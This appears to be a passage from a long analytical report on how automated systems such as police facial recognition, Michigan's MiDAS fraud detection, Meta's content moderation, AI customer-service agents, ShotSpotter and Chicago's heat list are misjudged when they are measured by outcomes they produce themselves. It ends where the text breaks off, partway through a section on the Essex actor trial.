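Pete Fussey, an academic who had reviewed London's live facial recognition cameras, responded to the disclosures by asking whether the technology is useful only to people who accept its biases. The laboratory's results suggest that accepting bias isn't necessary when the pictures are clear. At a threshold of 0.85, the software found 97% of the people in the database, and the differences between groups in false matches were not statistically significant. His concern may hold for blurred pictures searched against 19 million photographs.

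The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use, but the Home Office's summary suggests it is about 0.80 or lower. The summary puts the true positive rate at the operational setting at over 99%. In the laboratory's table, the rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the overall false positive rate is at least 2.7%. The Home Office did not give the false positive rate alongside the 99%. It acknowledged only that the software was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

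Outsiders could hardly have challenged the choice at the time. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The government has since promised an independent watchdog, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). It has also bought a replacement algorithm, which the Home Office says can run at settings with no significant differences between groups.

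### Relying on officers to catch the mistakes

The Home Office's main defence was that people check every result. A trained operator and an investigator both look at a match, and the investigator must find other evidence before acting. If they do this well, a loose threshold wastes their time but seldom harms anyone. The laboratory did not test these checks because its remit covered only the software.

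Bot Mutiny quotes the inspectorate's finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". RFR is retrospective facial recognition, the search of stored images. Some investigators acted on a possible match without making enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases this led to what the inspectors called inappropriate investigative action. Some of the leads or arrests therefore probably involved the wrong people here too.

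Wilding and Boffey found that, by November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned by mistake. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, adds that the inspectors found searches missing from police records. A suspect found through an unrecorded search would have trouble showing that the software was to blame.

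According to the inspectorate's latest figures, reported by CaraComp, police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, up from the usual 56% before the threshold was raised. Better pictures or a lower threshold could have caused the increase. Either way, it is a clear improvement by the forces' own measure.

### Three million faces or two thousand alerts

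For live facial recognition cameras, the police publish results that are easier to check. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using these cameras between September 2024 and September 2025. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) lists 203 deployments and 2,077 alerts, ten of which were false.

The force describes this as a false alert rate of 0.0003%, because it divides the ten mistakes by more than three million faces. Dividing them by the 2,077 alerts gives 0.5%, roughly 1,500 times higher. Both figures are correct. The rate per face is the chance that the software wrongly picks out a given passer-by, while the rate per alert is the chance that an officer acting on an alert will stop the wrong person.

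The rate of false alerts per face scanned looks small almost regardless of how the software performs, because so many people walk past. If all 2,077 alerts had been wrong, it would still have been about 0.07%. The rate per alert is less likely to look small for this reason, but it depends on how many wanted people happen to pass. Neither rate includes the wanted people the software missed.

The same dispute has arisen in Western Australia, where the group Civil Liberties Australia disagrees with how police calculated the error rate in a five-month trial. Police scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and had nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny. In London, the newspaper South West Londoner calculated that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

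The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people London's cameras wrongly identified were Black. The police force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on who walked past the cameras. Eight or more out of ten would occur by chance about 5% of the time if half the people at risk of a false alert were Black, and about once in 2,400 times if a quarter were. London's overall population is a poor guide to which share is closer, because the deployments are concentrated in particular neighbourhoods.

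### Who decides that an alert was right

Officers decide which alerts to record as false. When they stop someone, they can check the person's identity to see whether the alert was correct. But they did not stop four of the ten people counted as false alerts, so they must have judged those alerts false some other way.

For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) watched six of the force's early facial recognition trials from the control room and the street. The software produced 42 matches that they could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the software was wrong about 14 and right about eight.

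| What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|
| The 14 confirmed mistakes, out of 42 matches | 33% |
| The 14 confirmed mistakes, out of 22 people stopped | 64% |
| Confirmed mistakes and dismissed matches, out of 42 | 71% |
| Every match that no identity check confirmed, out of 42 | 81% |

A critic could accurately cite 81% and a supporter 33%. The 20 people whom nobody checked account for most of the difference. Some of the 16 whom officers dismissed may have been on the watchlist, in which case the officers overruled correct matches.

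None of this shows how the software performs today. The change from eight confirmed matches out of 42 to ten known mistakes out of 2,077 is far too large for record-keeping to explain. But people can still disappear into a crowd before anyone checks their identity, so some mistakes may go undiscovered. If another 20 of the 2,077 alerts had been mistakes, the true error rate would have been 1.4% instead of 0.5%, which is still low but nearly three times the published figure.

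### The watchlist as a second setting

The software was right about 99.5% of the time, but only 46% of alerts led to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025), a campaign group that opposes the cameras, complained that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. That appears to be true, but it results from whom the police put on the watchlist rather than from a fault in the software.

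Besides wanted people, London's watchlists include people under court-imposed conditions, such as registered sex offenders and stalkers, and most of them turn out to be obeying the conditions when officers check. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, the Metropolitan Police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach. Over the whole year, Jacques reports, 549 arrests were of people wanted by the courts, 347 of people wanted by the force and 85 for breaches of conditions. (These add up to 981, not 962, presumably because some people belonged to two categories.)

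Changing who is on the watchlist can therefore change the results as effectively as changing the threshold. Suppose 100 people on a watchlist walk past, and the software recognises them all and officers stop them. Fifty are wanted, and officers arrest 90% of them. The other 50 are under court conditions, and officers arrest 10% of them. The police make 50 arrests from 100 stops, a hit rate of 50%.

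If the police take the people under conditions off the list, they make 45 arrests from 50 stops and the hit rate rises to 90%, but they miss five breaches. If they instead replace those people with 50 more wanted people, including some wanted for trivial offences, they make 90 arrests from 100 stops. The software and its threshold are the same in all three cases.

A longer list also means that each passer-by is compared with more photographs, so adding names can increase false alerts even if the threshold stays the same. Fussey and Murray saw no clear link between the length of the list and the number of alerts in the early trials, but six deployments were too few to show whether one exists.

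Fussey and Murray found a more serious problem with the lists' contents. "Wanted" could mean anything from wanted by a court to wanted for questioning, and some entries were out of date. The software occasionally picked out someone listed for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with, and officers then arrested that person for something more minor. Fussey and Murray doubted that the minor offence would have put the person on the list. These arrests still count as successes in an arrest total, although the reason for the alert no longer applied.

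Someone reading the London log can't easily spot such cases. When asked which crimes led to the Carnival arrests, the Metropolitan Police said that its published deployment records don't include the type of crime, so a rape suspect and a person who missed a court date over a shoplifting charge each add one to the total.

The Home Office published more about the settings for a small trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports a watchlist of up to 4,868 people and a threshold of 0.64. The cameras saw about 7,500 faces, and officers intervened twice, with one intervention leading to an arrest or similar outcome. There were no false alerts, which is unsurprising in a trial this small, because London's rate is only about one false alert per 300,000 faces. The trial's target, a false alert rate of 0.1%,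 would have allowed seven false alerts.

### Croydon and the railway stations

Two London trials in 2025 and 2026 scanned similar numbers of people and made the same number of known mistakes, but had opposite results.

| | London, Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | Croydon pilot | Railway trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Over 3 million | Over 470,000 | Over 500,000 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| False alerts per million faces | About 3 | About 2 | About 2 |
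| Arrests | 962 | 173 | 0 |

In Croydon, the Metropolitan Police fixed facial recognition cameras to lampposts at either end of the high street and switched them on for 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026. The British Transport Police started a trial at London Bridge station in February 2026. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, puts the trial's cost at £320,000 and reports no arrests directly from facial recognition. By June, the trial had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

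At that point the railway trial had produced false alerts for 0.0003% of faces, the same rate as the Metropolitan Police, but all of its alerts were false. It would therefore rank equal to the most successful live facial recognition programme in Britain on false alerts per face, even though someone who cared only about arrests would call it worthless.

The software may have little to do with the difference between Croydon and the stations. The railway trial targeted people wanted for serious offences, according to Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial*. The Croydon cameras also led to 37 arrests for breaches of court conditions. Perhaps few people on the railway watchlist used those stations. The British Transport Police announced dates and places in advance, which could have warned them off, but the Metropolitan Police does this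 too and still makes arrests. The software may also have missed wanted people who walked past. Sending people known to be on the watchlist past the cameras, as testers did with actors in Essex, could have settled this.

Arrest rates varied by location even within one force. In Westminster, which is full of tourists, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than a million faces in 2025 and made 147 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. That is about one arrest for every 7,000 faces, compared with one for every 2,700 in Croydon.

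The force's strongest claim about Croydon concerns crime in the area, which fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier. Offences against women and girls fell by 21%. These figures are better evidence than the arrests, because issuing more alerts doesn't by itself lower the crime rate. Removing 173 wanted people from the streets plausibly had some effect, since 61% of the offences linked to the arrests had taken place in Croydon.

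But a fall in crime from one year to the next doesn't show what caused it. One arrest every 35 minutes implies about 100 hours of operation, so the cameras were on for little more than 2% of the six months. The force chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and crime in places chosen after a bad spell often falls anyway. It also chose Croydon because earlier facial recognition deployments there had gone well, so the cameras may already have been in use the year before. Judging the claim would require knowing how crime changed in similar town centres over the same period.

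Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, points out in *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* that the results came out just as the police and government were arguing for wider use. The timing is a reason to look for a comparison area, but not to disbelieve the numbers. The force's suggestion that facial recognition helped to reduce London's murder rate calls for the same caution, because many other things also affect that rate.

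### The police case for counting arrests

Police defend the arrest count by pointing to the people they have caught. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force's head, Mark Rowley, cited more than 2,100 arrests and said those arrested included people wanted for rape, domestic abuse and child sexual offences. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 involved violence against women and girls.

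Some outcomes after the arrests also support the police. By autumn 2025, the cameras had led to more than 1,400 arrests, and more than 1,000 of those arrested had been charged or cautioned. Police can issue cautions themselves, but a conviction requires a court, which has no stake in the cameras' success rate. The remaining arrests weren't necessarily mistakes, since a person arrested on a warrant may go back to court without facing a new charge.

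It is harder to tell how many of these people the police would have caught anyway, but how long they had been wanted offers a clue. One woman arrested in Croydon had been wanted for more than 20 years over an assault in 2004, and it is hard to believe that officers would have found her that week without the camera. Another arrest was of a man wanted for a rape committed in Croydon in November 2025. The pilot ended the following March, so he had been wanted for a few months at most, and ordinary detective work might have found him soon afterwards. If the force published how long each person had been wanted, outsiders could separate the arrests that probably depended on the camera from those that might have happened soon anyway.

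Some of the strongest examples involve people under court conditions. In July 2025, cameras in Lewisham, south-east London, picked out a registered sex offender whom a court had banned from hiding his internet history. Officers found that he was using an app to hide it, and he received a 20-month prison sentence. Biometric Update's *London police mark 1000 arrests through live facial recognition* describes the arrest of a 73-year-old registered sex offender who was with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order.

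These arrests would not have happened without an alert, but the software recognised the right man, and the police had put him on the watchlist so that they could make this kind of check. That makes them different from the arrest of a misidentified stranger who happens to have a knife. Most such checks find nothing, as 27 of the 30 did at the Carnival, so a commander who wanted a higher hit rate would have good reason to remove the people listed for these checks first.

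## Which other systems have been judged by results they produced?

Michigan had a real version of the imaginary benefits office that counts its own penalty notices as proven fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, a computer system there accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, often before any employee had looked at the file. Most of the accusations were wrong, but each one added to the fraud the state appeared to have found.

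### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared the earnings that people reported while claiming unemployment benefits with the wages their employers reported. If the two didn't match, it could issue a finding of fraud and a penalty without human review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud.

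The system looked very successful when judged by the amount of fraud it found or money it raised. Boing Boing (2016), drawing on the Guardian, reports that fraud claims spiked as soon as the system started, and that fines went into a fund the legislature later used to balance the state budget. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), raising revenue was one of the system's purposes.

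After Congressman Sander Levin pressed for an inquiry, the state agency and the US Department of Labor re-examined 22,427 of the unemployment fraud cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud.

Many of the mismatches were innocent. Northern Express describes a part-time worker who had to report her pay every week but received it every two weeks, so she divided each payment in half. Her employer reported what she had earned each week. The figures differed, the system labeled the difference fraud, and she needed a year and a half to clear her name.

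The agency also created mismatches by averaging wages over a quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the other eight. The average is $500 a week, so this person seems to have hidden $500 in each of those eight weeks.

Staff had played some part in the decision in about 28,000 other cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had rechecked 14,454 of these cases by May of that year and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. Averaged wages were a factor in 72% of the reversals. Staff may have prevented some errors, or they may have handled different kinds of cases, but they still let through many false accusations. If the same rate held for the rest of the 28,000, the system wrongly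 accused about 34,000 people in total. The Ford School puts the total at about 40,000.

The results of appeals had been an earlier sign of the problem. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals. The later review of the computer's decisions, which included cases nobody had appealed, upheld only 7%. That matters because innocent people have more reason to appeal, so the appeals figure alone could have been misleading. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify people properly, which kept them from appealing in time. An official who treated unchallenged findings as confirmed would therefore have included people who didn't know they had been accused.

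Such a system is loosened by changing the size or kind of mismatch that counts as fraud. Michigan's setting was already very loose, since the system treated an average as if it were a record of each week. The agency's review of its fraud determinations is believable because the agency had no incentive to exaggerate its own mistakes. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

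### Removals at Meta

Social media companies often report how many posts they remove. Meta uses software to estimate how likely a Facebook or Instagram post is to break the rules, and it can remove posts that score above a threshold. Meta reports the total as "content actioned". As in Michigan, the action is also the counted outcome, so a wrongful removal adds as much to the total as a correct one.

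Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* publishes a "proactive rate", the share of removed content that the company found before a user reported it. Lowering the threshold at which its software removes posts can raise this rate. Suppose the company removes 100 posts and its software found 80 of them first, a rate of 80%. If a lower threshold leads the software to remove another 100 posts, nearly all harmless and none reported by users, the rate rises to 90%.

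In January 2025 Meta scaled back its automated moderation. It had been removing millions of posts a day, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. The company raised the thresholds of its automated systems, added layers of review before some removals, and switched off the systems that made too many errors. For less serious violations, it began to rely more on users' reports.

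Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the next. Removals for hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* puts that figure at 7.4 million a year earlier. Meta had also rewritten its hate-speech rules to permit some posts it used to ban, so the higher thresholds explain only part of the decline in hateful-content removals.

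Meta emphasized its mistakes, which it said it had halved in the United States by the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. The digital rights group SMEX objected that mistakes had fallen partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. The objection is fair, because a company that makes 15 mistakes in every 100 removals and then removes half as many posts halves its mistakes without becoming more accurate. But if US removals fell by half, a 75% reduction in mistakes means that the share of removals that were wrong also halved.

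A company can avoid this ambiguity by reporting precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta estimates it by having reviewers label a sample of removed posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram, and by mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%. Precision has probably improved since December 2024, when one or two removals in ten may have been wrong, but the improvement looks smaller than a 75% cut in mistakes suggests. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted, which would still allow for more than 100 million mistakes.

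Precision is a kind of hit rate, so a company can raise it by removing only the most blatant posts. To find out how much rule-breaking content this leaves up, someone has to look at what remains online. Meta does this by measuring prevalence, the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) explains that staff label a sample of what people saw. Removing harmless posts can't improve this figure, and neither can removing a rule-breaking post that nobody would have seen, although that does add one to the removal count.

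For most kinds of content, prevalence hardly changed after January 2025, even though removals had fallen sharply. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception. The small change elsewhere suggests that many of the earlier removals had protected few people.

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
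| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The last two figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). About 20 in every 10,000 views are now of content that breaks the rules on violence, compared with six or seven before the change. The higher thresholds account for some of this increase, but not all of it, because the labelling changed too. In its report for the second quarter of 2025, Meta attributed that quarter's rise to "changes we made to reduce mistakes".

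Precision and prevalence together suggest that Meta removes fewer innocent posts and that users see somewhat more violence. Judging Meta only by removals would make its moderation seem to have collapsed, while judging it only by mistakes would suggest an enormous improvement.

However, all of these numbers come from Meta's own labels. In 2019 an outside advisory group with access to confidential details assessed the company's methods, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), but such an assessment is no substitute for labelling the posts again. In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would also help to measure prevalence. If the AI that labels the sample misses the same posts as the AI that handles removals, the measured prevalence will be too low.

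Outsiders can do this work if they can get the posts. Researchers sampled tweets for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) and had three people label each one under Twitter's policy at the time. This let them study how the company enforced its rules without relying on it to identify violations.

### Customers who stop replying

Many businesses now use AI agents to answer customers' questions, and some pay the provider for each "resolution". Most customers don't say whether their problem was solved, so the provider needs a rule for deciding when to count it as resolved.

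Intercom, which sells an agent called Fin, counts a confirmed resolution when the customer says Fin's last answer was satisfactory, and an assumed resolution when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Assumed resolutions therefore include customers who gave up as well as those who got the right answer. Fin costs $0.99 per resolution, according to My AskAI (2025), a competitor.

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a business. Of these, 200 confirm that Fin helped, 500 leave without saying whether it did, and 300 ask for a person. Fin's resolution rate is 70%, and the business pays $693 however many of the silent customers got what they needed. If 90% of them did, Fin helped 65% of all customers, but if only 40% did, it helped 40%.

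The provider or the business can raise the resolution rate without changing the AI. If they make it harder to reach a human agent and 100 of the 300 customers who wanted one give up, the rate rises to 80% and the bill to $792, even though Fin has helped no more customers than before.

The billing rules also affect how the agent should handle unclear questions. If Fin asks the customer to clarify and gets no reply, the conversation counts as abandoned and the business isn't charged, according to Fin's billing page. If Fin guesses at an answer and the customer leaves, the conversation can count as a billable resolution. The provider therefore earns more from an agent that guesses, at least until annoyed businesses cancel their contracts.

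In early 2025 a customer writing as bosbeest reported, in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, that when employees corrected a wrong answer from Fin before the customer could ask for a person, Intercom counted the conversation as an assumed resolution and charged for it. Intercom later told a customer event that a reply from an employee would cancel the charge, then withdrew this in bosbeest's thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. The charge therefore still depended on whether the customer asked for more help, even if an employee had to step in.

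Another customer in the earlier discussion saw confirmed resolutions rise from 15% to almost 30% after letting Fin learn from past conversations. If those are shares of all resolutions, more than 70% were still inferred from users' silence.

Another provider, SparrowDesk, bills for an assumed resolution after 24 hours of silence. Zendesk waits 72 hours, then uses a language model to judge from the conversation whether the agent dealt with the request. Zendesk calls the resolution "verified" if it did and "contained" if it didn't. This is stricter than counting silence alone, because the model can reject an answer that plainly missed the point. But the model has only the text to go on, so it can accept a conversation in which the agent promised a refund that never arrived.

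Zendesk says the definition of a resolution "varies wildly" across the market, so a business can't safely compare one provider's 70% resolution rate with another's. Even one provider's figures may not be comparable over time. *Zendesk AI Review (2026)* (Díaz, 2026), published by another vendor, reports that in May 2026 Zendesk changed the definition of its automation rate, and that the rate on customers' dashboards went up but their bills did not.

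Published comparisons are a weak substitute for an independent test. My AskAI says that one business, Freecash, tried its agent alongside Fin and found a difference of 1%, but My AskAI sells the cheaper product and chose to publicise the result. Even a fair comparison of resolution rates would not show how many silent customers either agent had helped. The simplest way to find out is to ask a random sample of them.

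### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

Correct alerts from Chicago's gunshot detection system are hard to confirm, because someone can fire a gun and leave before the police arrive.

ShotSpotter uses a network of microphones. Its software picks out bangs that might be gunfire and locates them, partly by comparing when the sound reached each microphone. A company employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police, who send officers if alerted. The company can make alerts more likely by having the software flag sounds that less closely resemble gunfire, or by telling employees to pass on sounds they are unsure about. The police will then be alerted to more gunshots, but also to more fireworks.

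The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers recorded a likely gun-related offence after 4,556 of them, or 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome.

ShotSpotter replied that its system was 97% accurate, according to Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). The two figures could both be true. If 97% of the alerts were gunfire, officers found evidence of a gun offence in about one in eleven of those cases. If only half were, they found it in about one in five or six. Either rate is possible when witnesses won't talk and shell casings are hard to find in the dark. But the company can't count mistakes it never hears about, so an accuracy figure that relies on complaints from the police will count an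 alert as correct if officers find an empty street and drive on.

Even the 9.1% may include some mistaken alerts. About 1,000 of the 4,556 offences were for unlawful use or possession of a gun, which a person can commit without firing a shot. If a firework sets off an alert and officers stop a man nearby who is carrying an illegal pistol, the police will record a gun offence.

Counting all arrests would make this worse. In one case in the report, officers responding to an alert for a single shot stopped a man who was walking out from the side of a building. They found a pipe and a small amount of crack cocaine, and arrested him. He is like the stranger with a knife in the London example. The Inspector General avoided the problem by counting gun offences separately.

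The report's monthly figures also make it possible to estimate a marginal hit rate.

| | January–May 2020 | January–May 2021 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,073 | 16,009 | 5,936 |
| Gun-related offences | 985 | 1,314 | 329 |
| Offences per 100 alerts | 9.8 | 8.2 | 5.5 |

Recorded gun offences rose by a third, but this may not reflect better detection. Only 5.5% of the additional alerts led to a recorded offence, little more than half the earlier rate. The lower rate doesn't show that anyone made the system less strict about what triggers an alert, since more people may have set off fireworks, or officers may have had less time to search each scene.

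Alerts also affected stops that had nothing to do with a particular shot. The inspectors read 72 stop reports that mentioned the system but didn't match an alert in the data. In ten of them, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for stopping or searching someone. Only one of those ten stops led to an arrest. If mistaken alerts give an area a reputation for gunfire, officers will search more people there, and any guns they find will seem to justify the alerts. The simulations of predictive policing produced the same loop, but here officers wrote down their reasons for the stops.

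Supporters of gunshot detection say that residents rarely call the police about gunfire. The Inspector General cites Brookings Institution research that found only 12.4% of shootings in Washington, DC, led to an emergency call. But that research used ShotSpotter's data to count the shootings. If half of the detections had been false and nobody had called about those, the true figure would have been about 25%. False detections therefore make residents look less likely to report gunfire, which makes the system look more necessary.

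Studies of crime itself don't depend on the alerts in this way. After St. Louis installed the sensors, emergency calls about gunfire fell by about 30% and police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80%, but researchers found no significant reduction in crime that they could attribute to the system. A study of 68 large American counties from 1999 to 2016 found no significant effect on gun homicides or on arrests for murder and weapons offences. The system might still save lives by getting help to wounded people sooner, but neither arrests nor crime rates would show this clearly. Chicago had agreed to pay $33 million for three years of the system, and its Inspector General concluded that the available data did not clearly demonstrate the system's value to the police.

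### Chicago's list of people at risk

In March 2013, Chicago's police gave district commanders a list of 426 people whom a statistical model and police officials had identified as at high risk of involvement in gun violence.

The model used co-arrests, in which police arrest two or more people together. It counted how many of a person's co-arrestees had later become homicide victims, and how many of the people arrested with those co-arrestees had. Each district was to receive the names of the 20 people with the highest scores, plus anyone whose score reached the maximum. The list was supposed to help prevent violence, but commanders received almost no guidance on how to use it. Most told their officers to contact the people on it.

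mathbabe's *Chicago’s “Heat List” predicts arrests, doesn’t protect people or deter crime* (2016) complains that Chicago's police arrested large numbers of people on their lists and then cited the share of arrested people who were on them as proof of accuracy. A police force can raise that share by making the list longer. If it listed everyone with a criminal record, it could claim to have predicted most of its arrests.

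*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) looked for an effect on violence. The police had refused to choose people for the list at random, which would have allowed the cleanest test. But some people with high scores had been left off, either because their district had many others with higher scores or because officials had used their discretion. The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim and gave more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, arrest history, risk score and other respects. After weighting, the comparison group was statistically equivalent to about 273 people. The researchers then adjusted for the remaining differences, including the somewhat higher risk scores of people on the list.

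| Outcome over one year | Relative chance for people on the list | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming a shooting victim | 0.80 | No |
| Becoming a murder victim | 1.04 | No |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |

The list did not appear to protect anyone, but people on it were almost three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting as those in the matched group. This estimate is very imprecise because it is based on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group. The study's standard error implies that the true ratio could plausibly be between 1.2 and 6.7. The researchers also tested several outcomes, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance.

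If the effect is real, police attention might have provoked people on the list into shooting more, but the researchers found little sign of this. The police offered a simpler explanation, which is that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.

Suppose people on the list are no more likely to shoot anyone than similar people who are not on it. Police normally solve one shooting in ten, but they solve three in ten when the shooter is on the list, because they check it first. People on the list will then be arrested for shootings three times as often, and a commander could mistake this for proof that the model had identified the most dangerous people.

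The arrests may still have been right. Saunders and colleagues thought the list might have improved justice by helping police identify more offenders. If so, it was useful for finding suspects, not for forecasting or preventing violence. The study counted arrests rather than convictions, so it can't show how many of the nine had shot someone.

Murders in Chicago had begun to fall before the list existed, but a careless evaluation could also have credited the list with the drop. After the list appeared, the city had 3.9 fewer homicides a month than the long-term trend predicted. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the list had started in an earlier month, they found a similar drop for every month they tried, back to October 2012. Only three of the 405 people killed in the year after the list appeared were on it, so it missed nearly everyone it was meant to protect.

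The model's developers later reported that an improved version had correctly predicted involvement in gun violence for 29% of the 400 people it ranked highest over 18 months, far better than chance. But if "involvement" includes arrests, and detectives were still consulting the list, the list itself may have led to some of the arrests that counted as correct predictions.

### How often did a mistake count as a success?

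The five systems differ most in what happens to the count when the system is wrong.

| | Output | Action | Counted outcome | How to loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Fraud flag | Penalty | Finding of fraud | Accept smaller or cruder mismatches |
| Meta | High score for a post | Removal | Removal | Lower the threshold |
| Customer service | Answer | Conversation ends | Resolution | Wait less time, or make people harder to reach |
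| ShotSpotter | Alert | Police response | Gun offence | Pass on more doubtful sounds |
| Chicago's list | Name on the list | Police attention | Arrest | Lengthen the list |

The yield on wrong targets was close to 100% in Michigan and in Meta's count of removals, as in the imaginary benefits office.

For customer service the yield is lower, because a customer who gets a bad answer can insist on speaking to a person. Nobody knows how much lower, since it depends on how many dissatisfied customers leave instead. For gun offences after a ShotSpotter alert, the yield can't be much above 9%, unless mistaken alerts somehow lead to more offences than correct ones. It would be 100% if the company or the police counted every alert as a shooting detected. The yield for Chicago's list is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the people arrested were innocent.

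Only some of these cases involved outside bodies, and those bodies checked different things. In Michigan, the US Department of Labor took part in a review that re-decided individual cases. Chicago's Inspector General was independent of both ShotSpotter and the police, but relied on what officers recorded after each alert. Saunders and colleagues were also independent, but used police arrest records. Meta's reviewers re-examine individual posts, but they work for Meta. Customer-service providers apply their own definitions, and Zendesk has a language model check the result.

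It also matters who pays for a false success. A business that uses Fin pays $0.99 for each one, and its employees can read the conversation, so bosbeest could spot the problem and complain publicly. In Michigan, the accused paid the state, sometimes without knowing what they had supposedly done. The automatic findings continued for almost two years.

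## How can a system be tested on cases whose answers are known?

Between 2016 and 2020, police in London and South Wales ran nearly 80 facial recognition trials on real crowds, using watchlists of people they wanted to find. They counted alerts, mistakes and arrests, but could not count the wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert, because nobody knew who was in the crowd. As a result, they never measured the true positive rate. They also had no reliable data on racial bias, since officers had to guess the ethnicity of the people the software flagged.

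Police records still have this gap. Like London's log, Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has no column for people the software missed.

In 2017 and 2018, German police tested facial recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station on hundreds of volunteers whose photographs they had put on the watchlist. Each volunteer carried a transmitter that showed when they passed the cameras, so police could count every pass without an alert as a miss.

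Such a test needs enough people. At the Nice Carnival in 2019, French police had only eight volunteers for one part of their trial, and the city declared the trial a success. Even a perfect result would have been weak evidence that the software worked well, because software that misses three people in ten has about a 6% chance of recognising all eight.

A trial with volunteers can measure how well software recognises faces, and a trial with real suspects can measure whether it helps police catch anyone, but neither can measure both. Testers can measure some of both by placing test cases with known answers, called seeded cases, among real ones.

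### Actors in Chelmsford

Essex Police commissioned a test of this kind from two University of Cambridge researchers, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey. In February 2025, 188 actors of different ages, sexes and ethnicities walked past facial recognition cameras in Chelmsford during a live police deployment. The researchers knew who was on the watchlist and who had passed, so they could count misses and mistaken matches.

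Corsight's live facial recognition software recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at Essex Police's usual threshold of 55, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The National Physical Laboratory had measured 89% for the company's software at the same threshold.

The force could not have learned from its own records which figure was closer to the truth. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the officer who authorises the force's deployments, lists 350 correct alerts from 76 deployments. If the software recognises 89% of the people it is looking for, about 390 of them passed the cameras and it missed roughly 40. If it recognises 50.7%, about 690 passed and it missed 340. The force would record the same alerts and arrests in both cases.

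### Why did the two tests disagree?

With this many actors, chance can't explain a gap of nearly 40 percentage points. The two tests differed in several ways that might.

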